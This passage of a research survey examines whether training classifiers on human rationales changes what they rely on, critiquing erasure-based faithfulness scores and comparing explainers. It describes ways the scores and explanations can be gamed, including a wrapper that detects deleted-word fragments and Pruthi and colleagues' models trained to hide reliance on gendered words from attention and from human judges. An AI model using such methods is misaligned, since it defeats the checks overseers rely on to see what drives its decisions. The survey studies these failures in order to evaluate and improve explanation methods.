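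The wrapper is a poor way to cheat, because anyone who inspected the program would find it, but it convincingly shows that erasure scores can rise without a change in reliance. The demonstration also extends to the comparison recommended in the previous section, where the experimenter deletes the same human rationale from every model's input. A developer who supervises with rationales has them for the whole training set, and could train a detector on texts with the rationales deleted.

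### Training that optimises the scores

Nobody trains a case detector by accident. Some methods, however, put the erasure scores into the training loss. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with an extractor, a network that learns to highlight the words people marked. Their loss is

L = L_label + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_expl,

where the α's are weights and L_expl compares the extractor's highlights with the human rationale. Write CE(·) for the label loss on a given input. The comprehensiveness term is then

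L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m.

L_comp falls as the classifier does worse on the remainder x∖r than on the whole text x, until the gap reaches a margin m. L_suff is the corresponding loss for the highlighted tokens alone. A classifier can lower L_comp by depending more on the highlighted words, or by learning to recognise remainders and answer them badly, as the wrapper does. L_comp has the same value in both cases.

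One experiment by Chan and colleagues fixed the highlights in advance and trained only the classifier, on the film-review snippets of the SST dataset. After training, comprehensiveness was 0.171 for random highlights, 0.232 for the human rationales and 0.242 for their inverse, the words that people had left unmarked. An ordinary sentiment classifier is unlikely to depend as much on the unmarked words as on the marked ones. They do not report how the same highlights score on an ordinary classifier, so the size of the increase is unknown. Unlike comprehensiveness, sufficiency (where lower is better) was still better for the human rationales (0.249) than for their inverse (0.357).

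The full method, with separate networks for classifying and highlighting, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.319, against 0.119 for an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients. But the baseline used only three steps along the gradient path, to save computation, and the same classifier scored 0.278 with 1,000 steps. About four-fifths of the apparent gain could therefore be obtained without changing the classifier, and the remaining 0.041 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.090. The gain in sufficiency, where lower is better, holds up better against the 1,000-step baseline. A version whose two networks share their lower layers scored 0.113, against 0.195 for that baseline.

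Chan and colleagues also trained a version with two separate networks and no erasure terms. The extractor learned from human rationales and the classifier from labels, so the explanation loss could not affect the classifier, and the extractor's highlights were only a display. Their comprehensiveness was 0.142, higher than the 0.119 of the three-step explanation computed from the classifier itself. People mark words that usually matter to sentiment classifiers too, so an extractor that imitates human highlighting well scores fairly well even on a classifier it has no connection to.

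Chan and colleagues trained a classifier with the full method on film reviews and tested it on posts from a white supremacist forum. It failed at the new task, with an F1 of about 10 out of 100, but its sufficiency score was still better than the three-step baseline's (0.115 against 0.245, where lower is better). They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks. But a learned habit of answering short fragments confidently would also carry over, and it could lower the sufficiency score too.

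In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) use the same two erasure terms, with a technique that lets the classifier's losses also train the extractor. Their main task is natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then test the model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it uses shallow strategies such as assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other.

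| Test set | Comprehensiveness, without → with extra losses | Sufficiency, without → with (low is good) | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (same source as training) | 0.243 → 0.329 | 0.205 → 0.059 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| MNLI (other sources) | 0.212 → 0.310 | 0.206 → 0.109 | 74.7 → 74.1 |
| HANS | 0.272 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.071 | 67.1 → 66.1 |

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini take the e-SNLI scores as evidence that the model "genuinely relies" on its rationales. If the model had given up shallow strategies in favour of the words people marked, its accuracy on HANS should have risen, but it fell by a point. This does not refute their view, because the model may rely on the highlighted words and still combine them in a shallow way. It does show that both erasure scores can improve a great deal, even on unfamiliar data, without the predictions improving.

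Neither paper checks whether the trained classifiers respond to the missing words themselves or to the broken text that erasure leaves. This concern applies less to plain rationale supervision, which rarely presents the classifier with a fragment. Training therefore did not reward models such as those of Mathew and colleagues or Eilertsen and colleagues for treating fragments specially. These models respond to fragments arbitrarily, which adds noise to their erasure scores but need not favour the supervised model.

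### What masked images did in visual question answering

The clearest case of ordinary training producing a special response to masked inputs comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models with human annotations of the objects that matter to each question. Their models receive an image as a list of detected objects, each with its own vector. Ying and colleagues hide an object by setting every number in its vector to −1.

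Their method adds four objectives to the label loss:

- **Sufficiency:** predict the right answer when only the marked objects remain.
- **Uncertainty:** spread probability evenly over all answers when only the unmarked objects remain.
- **Invariance:** make the explainer's scores for unmarked objects as close to zero as possible.
- **Alignment:** make the explainer's scores as similar as possible to the human annotation, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

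The invariance and alignment objectives act on the model's explanations, as rationale supervision does. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives act on its answers to masked images, so they train something close to what the erasure scores measure. For comparison, Ying and colleagues also trained models to answer from random subsets of the objects, which needs no human annotation.

They measured accuracy on questions like those in training and on a shifted set. To create the shift, they grouped questions by their opening words and divided each group unevenly between the two sets, so that guesses based on question type would transfer badly. Three other metrics use masked images: accuracy when only marked objects remain, how often the answer stays the same when random unmarked objects are added to the marked ones, and the model's confidence when only unmarked objects remain. The last column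 of the table gives the rank correlation between an explainer's scores and the human annotation. All figures are for CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, and are multiplied by 100.

| Objective added to the label loss | Accuracy | Accuracy, shifted questions | Accuracy, marked objects only | Same answer with unmarked objects added | Confidence, unmarked objects only (low is good) | Match with annotation |
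|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 28.8 |
| Random subsets | 71.7 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 81.4 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| All four | 72.8 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 |

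In the uncertainty row, the model most likely learned to treat any image with hidden objects as unanswerable, whichever objects they were. Its confidence without the marked objects fell from 55.2 to 4.2, which could also suggest that it had come to depend on them entirely. But its accuracy with only the marked objects fell from 48.8 to 10.8, while its accuracy on whole images stayed at 71. No one designed it to detect hidden objects, and the training objective seems reasonable.

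Most of the benefit of the sufficiency objective came from practice with masked images. Accuracy on marked objects rose from 48.8 to 73.6 when the model trained on random subsets of objects, and to 76.9 when the subsets were chosen using human annotations. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore required no information about which objects mattered. A study that reported only the 48.8 and 76.9 figures would seem to show that annotation had taught the model to use the right objects.

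The invariance objective is the most direct test of whether a change is cosmetic. It trains the explainer's scores for unmarked objects towards zero, yet adding those objects changed the model's answers slightly more often than before, and confidence from unmarked objects alone rose from 55.2 to 71.4. By these measures, the model did not learn to ignore the objects. The alignment objective did better, raising accuracy from marked objects to 61.2 and achieving the highest accuracy on shifted questions of any single objective, so training an explanation can evidently affect what a model does.

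The full method improved accuracy on shifted questions by 7 points over ordinary training, and by 2 to 3 points on two datasets of photographs. The improvement depended on correct annotations, since the method did worse than ordinary training when they were random. Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one objective at a time. Accuracy on shifted questions fell from 43.8 to 36.7 when they did this for sufficiency, but was slightly higher, at 44.2, when they did it for invariance. The invariance objective's contribution therefore seems to have depended little on which objects people marked.

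Ying and colleagues next tested whether the masked-image metrics help predict a model's accuracy on shifted questions. They fitted statistical models to about 90 trained networks at a time and tested the predictions on ten others. Predictions from ordinary accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted questions, and adding the three metrics lowered the correlation to 0.852. On their own, the metrics correlated at 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. Of three further combinations of model and dataset, only one showed an improvement, from 0.859 to 0.875. These results count against using such metrics as a substitute for out-of-domain data. They are less decisive about whether the metrics capture reliance, because the shift changed the mix of question types and answers, and a model that relies on the right objects may still answer poorly after such a change.

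Their last analysis compares the plausibility of explanations with the accuracy of answers across 4 million test predictions. Among explanations with high faithfulness on the deletion scores, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 per cent for the least plausible to about 90 per cent for the most plausible. Plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy among explanations that scored as unfaithful. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. These results agree with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. However, the explanations were sorted into faithful and unfaithful using the same masked images, and the pattern is a correlation. The model trained on all four objectives was the most accurate in the table, although its explanations matched the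 annotation less well than the ordinary model's.

### Retraining after deletion

If the problem is that fragments are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train a model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019 called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the top-scoring features from both training and test data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means that the deleted features contained information the new model could not recover.

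Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list several problems with testing an explanation by deleting the words it marks as important and retraining the model. Training many models takes a lot of compute. The deletions can leak the correct label, because which words are missing may depend on it. When the data is redundant, a faithful explanation can look bad because the new model learns from the words that remain. A later version of the test reduces this problem by recomputing the explanation after each round of deletion. The most serious problem is that the test measures the retrained model instead of the original.

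Retraining a classifier on reduced texts cannot test whether rationale supervision changed what the original classifier relies on. If the experimenter deletes "hate" from every review and a new classifier learns to predict from "movie", its accuracy shows that "movie" is informative, but not which word the supervised classifier used. The experimenter also cannot repeat the supervised training on the reduced texts, because the rationales that the explanation loss uses as targets have been deleted.

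### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues keep the model of interest but train it differently. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Comprehensiveness also fell, often sharply. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best highlights found by random search scored 0.558 for ordinary models and 0.316 for models trained on masked copies. Comprehensiveness fell similarly in the random-subset models of Ying and colleagues, from 0.476 to 0.225. Hase and colleagues reason that it is easier to find a set of words whose removal drives confidence to 0 or 1 when the resulting inputs are unfamiliar. Part of the fall may reflect a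 real change in reliance, because a model trained with missing words may depend less on any particular one. The fall is far larger than the differences between the supervised and unsupervised hate speech classifiers.

Madsen and colleagues mask half the texts in each training batch, at rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent, and leave the other half whole. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on whole texts. They also test whether masked texts still fall outside the distribution the model learned from, by comparing its internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. The test can detect a mismatch but cannot prove there is none. It found almost no mismatches in models trained with masking, but often found them in models trained without it.

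They then mask tokens in the order an explainer ranks them and compare the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, removing the words that most lowered confidence when masked individually beat random masking by an average of 51.6 points. Ferreira and colleagues used input times gradient as a supervised explainer. Its signed version, which separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, did 3.7 points worse than random masking. A popular explainer can evidently be wrong even about a model that is easy to test.

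To compare supervised and unsupervised models, researchers would need to use masked training for both, and the result would hold only for models trained that way. Masked training may also work against the supervision. A copy of the example review that reads "I [gap] this movie" is still labeled "negative", so the classifier learns to predict "negative" from "movie", which the rationale was supposed to discourage. In the table above, training on random subsets lowered the match with human annotation from 28.8 to 17.3, which is consistent with this effect.

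Even when training has made masked texts familiar, a network can still detect the mask symbol and treat those texts differently from whole ones. Masked training makes accidental rises in the score less likely, because the label loss now penalises wrong answers on fragments. It protects less against a developer who adds another loss targeting the specific words the test will delete. Hsia and colleagues object more broadly that making masked texts familiar still gives no positive reason to think the scores measure something useful.

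Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a 2021 method that trains a second model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the highlighted tokens alone. The method is meant to catch highlights that merely encode the answer. The researchers took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without using the classifier any further. With ten highlighted words, the second model was right 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass. With 100 words, it was right 92.4 per cent of the time.

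### Filling the gap with fluent text

An experimenter can use a language model to fill the gap left by a removed word. Hase and colleagues tried this by using BERT to generate replacement words and averaging the classifier's predictions over them. They compared it with four other ways of removing random words, measuring how accurate ordinary classifiers remained under each. Hiding words from the attention mechanism and replacing them with the mask symbol worked best. Accuracy with BERT's fluent replacements was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the better of those two methods.

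One likely reason is that a fluent replacement adds its own meaning. If "hate" is erased from "I hate this movie", a language model filling the gap may well propose "love", and the classifier's confidence in "negative" will then fall as much because "love" was added as because "hate" was removed. If the model proposes "hate" again, nothing has been removed. Fluent replacements make the edited review read like a real one, but the size of the change in confidence depends on the replacement, so the experimenter has to choose it deliberately and know the correct label for the new text.

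## Asking explainers that were not supervised

Deleting a word breaks the text and replacing it adds new meaning, so another test leaves the text alone and changes the explainer. If supervision has made a model rely more on "hate" in "I hate this movie", importance measures that were not used in training should also give "hate" a higher score than they give it in an unsupervised model. If only the supervised explainer gives it a higher score, training has probably changed little besides the displayed explanation. Ferreira and colleagues call this second outcome "hacking" the explanation loss, and they designed their study to detect it.

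### The procedure

1. Train several models with the explanation loss and several without it, varying the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training.
2. Run every explainer on the same held-out texts and measure how well its scores match the human rationales. Ferreira and colleagues mainly use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen rationale token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked token. A perfect match gives 100, and random scores give 50.
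3. For each explainer, compare its token rankings in a supervised and an unsupervised model. Kendall's rank correlation does this by taking the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders.
4. Compute the same correlation between two unsupervised models with different seeds. Supervision has changed the rankings only if it lowers the correlation below this level.

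Suppose an unsupervised explainer ranks the words of the example review, from most to least important, as "movie", "hate", "this", "I" in an ordinary model and "hate", "movie", "this", "I" in a supervised one. AUC rises from 67 to 100 because "hate" now outranks all three unmarked words instead of two. One of the six word pairs has changed order, so the rank correlation between the two models is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. If the rankings from two ordinary models trained with different seeds also correlate at 0.67, a new seed alone could have produced the change. In that case, only a consistent rise in AUC over many texts and seeds would be evidence that supervision had an effect.

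AUC changes only when the word ranking moves towards or away from the rationale, while the correlation changes with any reordering, even among unmarked words. Neither measure depends on the size of the scores, so if "hate" already ranks first, the model's reliance on it could double without affecting either.

### Six explainers on a sentiment classifier

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts, on 6,920 film-review snippets from SST-2. They supervised top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient, and trained 15 seeds for each condition. For the analysis they added three explainers that need too much time or memory to use in training:

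- **ALTI** estimates how much each position contributes to the output of a layer's attention block, taking account of the vectors as well as the attention weights. It then combines the layers much as rollout does.
- **DecompX** splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and follows those parts up through the whole network. This includes the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which ALTI leaves out.
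- **DecompX with classifier** follows the parts one step further, through the final classification layer to the class score.

The table gives the AUC of each explainer under the usual joint loss.

| Supervised explainer | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
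| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Supervising attention raised its match with the rationales by 43 points, while four of the other five explainers moved by 0.3 points or less. For every explainer except attention, rank correlations between a supervised and an unsupervised model were about as high as those between two unsupervised models. DecompX with classifier had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across ordinary seeds, so 15 seeds would probably have been enough to detect a two-point shift.

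Ferreira and colleagues also computed AUC for each layer. Supervising attention changed the scores at the top layer but not at lower layers, as expected from the equal-vectors argument.

Classification still improved a little. With attention supervised, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, a set of full-length film reviews, and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp reviews of businesses. Most of the gain came from having fewer bad runs, and the standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4. The unsupervised explainers provide almost no evidence linking the better out-of-domain scores to the better highlights, and general regularisation is a likelier cause.

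ALTI is the exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues describe this rise as small, but it is not noise, because it is nearly six times its standard error given the variation between seeds. Either supervision changed some of what the model relies on, or ALTI responds to the changed attention weights for another reason. Their further experiments help to decide between these possibilities.

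### Forcing the explanation loss down

Joint training hardly changed rollout or input times gradient even when it supervised them, so it cannot show what would happen if those explainers did match the rationales. Ferreira and colleagues first trained models on the explanation loss alone to find how low it could go. For rollout the minimum was 0.032, and joint training had stopped at 0.064. They then changed the objective to

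minimise L_label subject to L_expl ≤ b,

with the bound b set close to that minimum. In place of a fixed λ, training adjusts the weight of the explanation loss as it goes, raising it while the loss exceeds the bound. They kept only versions of a model whose explanation loss on validation texts was within 10 per cent of the bound. No jointly trained model had met the bound.

| Supervised explainer (constrained) | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier | F1, SST-2 test | F1, Movies |
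|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Constrained supervision of rollout substantially raised every explainer's match. ALTI's rise is weak confirmation because ALTI combines layers in a similar way to rollout. Input times gradient has much less in common with rollout, and its match rose by 17 points, while DecompX's rose by 24. This is good evidence that training changed which words shape the model's output. DecompX stayed at 57.8 when attention was the target but reached 81.3 here, which also answers a possible objection to the joint results, that DecompX might be too insensitive to register any change.

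Constrained supervision of attention had the opposite result. It brought attention very close to the rationales without lowering F1 on SST-2, but DecompX's score did not rise. ALTI's score rose again, to 68.3. In a network trained on the attention loss alone, ALTI's score rose further, to 78.2, while DecompX's fell to 53.0. That network never learned to classify, so ALTI's high score cannot mean that the network was classifying from the rationales. ALTI computes its attributions partly from the top-layer attention weights, so at least part of the rise probably comes directly from them. A study that used ALTI as its only unsupervised explainer would have reported that supervising attention changed what the model relied on.

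The evidence that supervising input times gradient affected all the explainers is more mixed than Ferreira and colleagues suggest. The match for DecompX with classifier, which follows each word's contribution through to the class score, rose by only 2.8 points. Its average precision, a second measure of the match, went from 59.8 to 60.4, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between the supervised seeds. Training was also unstable. Only about one seed in three reduced both losses, and the researchers trained extra models until they had 15.

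A network trained only on the rollout loss had an AUC of 83.3 for DecompX and 77.1 for DecompX with classifier, slightly higher than the constrained model that had also learned the labels. Explainers outside the loss can therefore attribute a network's output mainly to the rationale words even when the network hasn't learned what those words imply about the label.

### Why rollout is harder to satisfy with a cosmetic change

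Suppose the lower layers have filled two positions, "hate" and "movie", with the same mixture: 20 per cent from the word "hate" and 80 per cent from the word "movie". The top layer gives the first position a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. Top-layer attention then displays 0.9 for "hate". Rollout traces the mixture back to the words. Leaving out its allowance for the part of each vector that bypasses the mixing, its score for "hate" is

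0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Changing the top-layer weights cannot change this figure, because they always add up to 1 and both positions hold the same mixture. Training can raise the rollout score only by making the lower layers attend more to "hate", which normally changes the vectors the classifier uses to predict the label.

Rollout can still give misleading scores, because it counts attention weights and ignores the vectors they multiply. A network could attend heavily to "hate" in every layer while keeping the word's value vector close to zero, so that the word scored high but contributed almost nothing. DecompX accounts for the vectors, and its large rise under constrained rollout suggests that training did not produce such a network, although nobody in this experiment tried to make it do so.

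The difference also appeared when Ferreira and colleagues kept the joint loss and raised λ step by step from 0 to 100. With a large enough λ, both attention and rollout reached their minimum explanation loss. The label loss rose along the way, but it rose less for attention, because attention could be made to match the rationales with little change to the rest of the network.

### Why more reliance did not bring better accuracy

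The constrained rollout models relied more on the rationale words, yet their F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST-2 itself, 2.0 on Yelp, 2.0 on IMDB film reviews and 2.5 on Amazon reviews. It also fell by 1.5 points on Movies, but that is within the variation between seeds. A model that had stopped using cues specific to SST-2 should have lost accuracy there but gained it on the other datasets, whereas these models became somewhat worse at classifying sentiment overall.

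The striking fall on Movies, from 91.0 to 75.8 with input times gradient constrained, is weaker evidence than it looks. Its standard deviation was 15.1, so the models differed enormously from one another. The falls also follow the length of the texts:

| Test set | Average length in tokens | Fall in F1, input times gradient | Fall in F1, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Amazon | 107 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
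| Yelp | 168 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| IMDB | 288 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Movies | 786 | 15.2 | 1.5 |

The models with input times gradient constrained may have had a problem with long texts, regardless of which words they relied on. Rollout shows no such pattern, so length does not explain its losses.

Several things probably contributed to the lack of improvement. The first is that there was little to repair. The ordinary model scored 94.4 on both SST-2 and Yelp, so there is no sign that it depended heavily on cues that work only in SST-2. In Dembinsky and colleagues' image experiments, the gains were clearest where the ordinary model had learned a strong shortcut, and there was no noteworthy gain on images without one.

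The shift in reliance also carried over only partly to new kinds of text. Ferreira and colleagues had a language model draft rationales for 50 short Yelp reviews from five hand-marked examples, then corrected the drafts. With rollout constrained, DecompX's match with these rationales rose from 60.3 to 67.9, or about 8 points, compared with 24 on SST-2. They could not run DecompX or ALTI on Movies because its reviews are too long.

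For attention and rollout, the explanation loss uses a target that gives equal weight to every marked token and none to the others. Human annotators mark the words that best justify a label, but they don't specify how much each word should count. An unmarked "but" or "although" can change how much the praise before it should count. Forcing the explanation loss close to its minimum leaves the model little freedom to use such words, which is consistent with the rise in label loss as λ increased.

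Ferreira and colleagues found no relation across individual models between the match with rationales and out-of-domain F1, whether they measured the match on SST-2 or on the out-of-domain texts. They conclude that reliance on rationale words does not seem to cause the out-of-domain improvements. This is well supported for the joint models, which improved without any clear sign of greater reliance. The conclusion is narrower for the constrained models, because these are an extreme case. A moderate shift towards the rationale might still help, and the experiment with rising λ does not rule this out because it tracked losses on SST-2, not out-of-domain accuracy.

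### Which explainers find a cue that drives the model

If an unsupervised explainer's output stays the same after rationale supervision, that is informative only if the output would have changed had the model's reliance changed. Testing an explainer for this requires a model whose reliance is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by inserting invented tokens into copies of real texts and using those tokens to set the copies' labels. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In the other two, the label depends on two tokens, either because one counts only when the other is present or because their order matters.

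They then checked that the models used the cues. On texts whose labels followed the planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. So the planted tokens must have driven the first group's predictions on those texts. *Precision* is the share of planted tokens that an explainer ranks at the top, meaning first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair. The ranges below cover three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and a set of toxic Wikipedia comments.

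| Explainer | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Input times gradient found every single-token cue in the LSTM but missed the decisive token in BERT for 41 to 71 per cent of texts. The length of the gradient vector identified cues almost perfectly in BERT but often found only one token of a pair in the LSTM. Details that papers seldom discuss also mattered. For example, changing the blank input of integrated gradients from mask symbols to zeros lowered its precision on BERT from 0.71 to 0.29 for single-token cues in SST-2.

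These results weaken one part of the evidence from Ferreira and colleagues. The score for input times gradient barely changed when they supervised attention jointly, from 50.7 to 50.6, but a method that often fails to identify a word the prediction depends on entirely could easily miss a partial shift in reliance. The comparison is inexact because Bastings and colleagues used signed scores on BERT, while Ferreira and colleagues used absolute values on a different network. The case that supervising attention did not change what the model relies on therefore depends mainly on DecompX, which Bastings and colleagues did not test.

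Ferreira and colleagues chose their explainers differently, by computing normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the ordinary model. ALTI and the two versions of DecompX scored best. This check is reasonable, but it depends on the model's outputs for fragments, so it has the same problems as erasure scores. Planted cues avoid these problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explainers, points out that they provide a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which a human rationale alone cannot provide.

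Planted cues are a limited test, because an invented token that determines the label is easier for an explainer to find than an ordinary word whose influence has grown by a third. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. A developer could still use their method to screen explainers on the same network and task before applying them to supervised models, and drop any that fail to find even a planted token.

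### What agreement and disagreement between explainers mean

Explainers often disagree about the same prediction. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues use as an example, the length of the gradient vector gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and input times gradient give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier had linked an actor's name to the label could find support for either answer.

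The ordinary sentiment model of Ferreira and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its match with the human rationales was 27.9 by rollout, well below chance, and 59.0 by ALTI, above chance. The test therefore compares each explainer with itself across models. Comparing a supervised model's attention scores with its DecompX scores would reveal a large gap, but some gap would exist even without supervision.

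Agreement between explainers doesn't guarantee that they are right either, because they can share a method and its errors. On BERT, integrated gradients with a blank input of zeros had the same precision as input times gradient in all nine planted-cue tests, so reporting both would add almost nothing.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that explainers can agree with one another more closely than they match a model's behavior. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from 116 features inside the language model GPT-2 Small, rather than from input words, and scored each feature's importance with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of input times gradient. The three sets of scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how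 far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The scores correlated with the size of these shifts at only 0.20 to 0.28 and had no reliable relation to their direction.

Part of this gap comes from the design, because the explainers scored how much each feature mattered to the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output. A feature can matter to one and not the other, so we can't tell from these figures how often explainers mislead when they explain the same output that the experimenter measures. Still, the figures show that two explainers can have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and be only weakly related to measured effects.

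When rationale supervision raises the scores of several explainers, the result is more convincing the more those explainers differ in method from the supervised one and from each other. If none of the scores change, the result is more convincing when the experimenter has seen them change in other conditions. Ferreira and colleagues meet both requirements better than most, since their constrained rollout models changed the scores of explainers based on gradients as well as those based on attention. The most direct way to resolve a disagreement such as the one between ALTI and DecompX would be to delete the human rationales from the inputs of both kinds of model and compare the drops in confidence, but they did not report that comparison.

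### Evidence from other models and tasks

Ferreira and colleagues note that their study is limited to one pretrained model and one task, sentiment analysis. They think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, because their questions are about the method itself. The argument from the structure of attention applies to any transformer, but how much training changes attention without changing what the model relies on may still depend on the model and the data. When Kamp and colleagues supervised attention, average classification performance improved in 6 to 8 of their 14 task versions, depending on the model. Most of BERT's improvements were consistent over resampled training runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were. They did not apply unsupervised explainers, so their results don't show whether supervision changed what the models relied on.

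In the closest replication, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that SHAP explanations for BERT and DeBERTa did not follow the changes in supervised attention.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) report a small positive result in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They trained RoBERTa on the HateXplain posts with a second output that predicts, for each token, whether annotators marked it. The explanation loss applied only to this output, so it could affect the classification only through the layers that the two outputs share. The loss did not include integrated gradients or SHAP, but their agreement with the annotators' rationales, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.55 to 0.58 for integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP.

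The two explainers work differently, but their scores moved by the same amount, which suggests a real if modest change. However, Talukdar and colleagues do not report how much either score varies between seeds, and the test requires comparing the change with that variation. They also give two accuracies for RoBERTa trained on labels alone, 69.2 and 74.8 per cent, a gap several times larger than the 0.8 points that rationales added.

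None of these later studies repeated the constrained training, so the finding that a model can be made to rely more on rationale words, with a loss of accuracy, still comes from a single network trained on short film-review snippets.

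## Models that mislead several explainers at once

If training can raise the scores that several unsupervised explainers give "hate" without changing what the model relies on, then higher scores from all of them after supervision don't show that the model relies on the word more. In 2019 and 2020, several groups deliberately built models with misleading explanations. Their experiments prove that such models can exist, but not that ordinary rationale supervision produces them.

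### Less attention to forbidden words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, penalised attention to words that a classifier needed. To the label loss they added

R = −λ log(1 − a),

where a is the share of attention that falls on the forbidden words. The first of their tasks was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with gendered words forbidden. The data contained few female surgeons or male physicians, so those words helped to predict the label. Another task was to classify biographies by the gender of their pronouns, with the pronouns forbidden. For a third, they added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film-review snippet and forbade the review itself. The table gives percentages for λ = 0.1.

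| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, no penalty → penalty | Attention on forbidden words, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 → 96.4 | 50.3 → 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9 → 0.01 |
| Gender, word vectors only | 66.8 | 100 → 99.4 | 99.2 → 3.4 |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3 | 100 → 100 | 96.8 → almost 0 |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 → 60.6 | 77.7 → 0.04 |
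| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.9 | 59.0 → under 0.01 |

The penalised models must still have used the forbidden words, because models trained without those words scored lower. The evidence is strongest for gender and for BERT on sentiment. In the occupation task the gap is only two or three points, so gendered words may have decided few cases. The penalty sometimes hurt performance, as the LSTM lost 16 points on sentiment.

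Three graduate students then judged 50 biographies with the LSTM's attention highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated the penalised model's highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary model's (2.67 versus 3.00 on a four-point scale).

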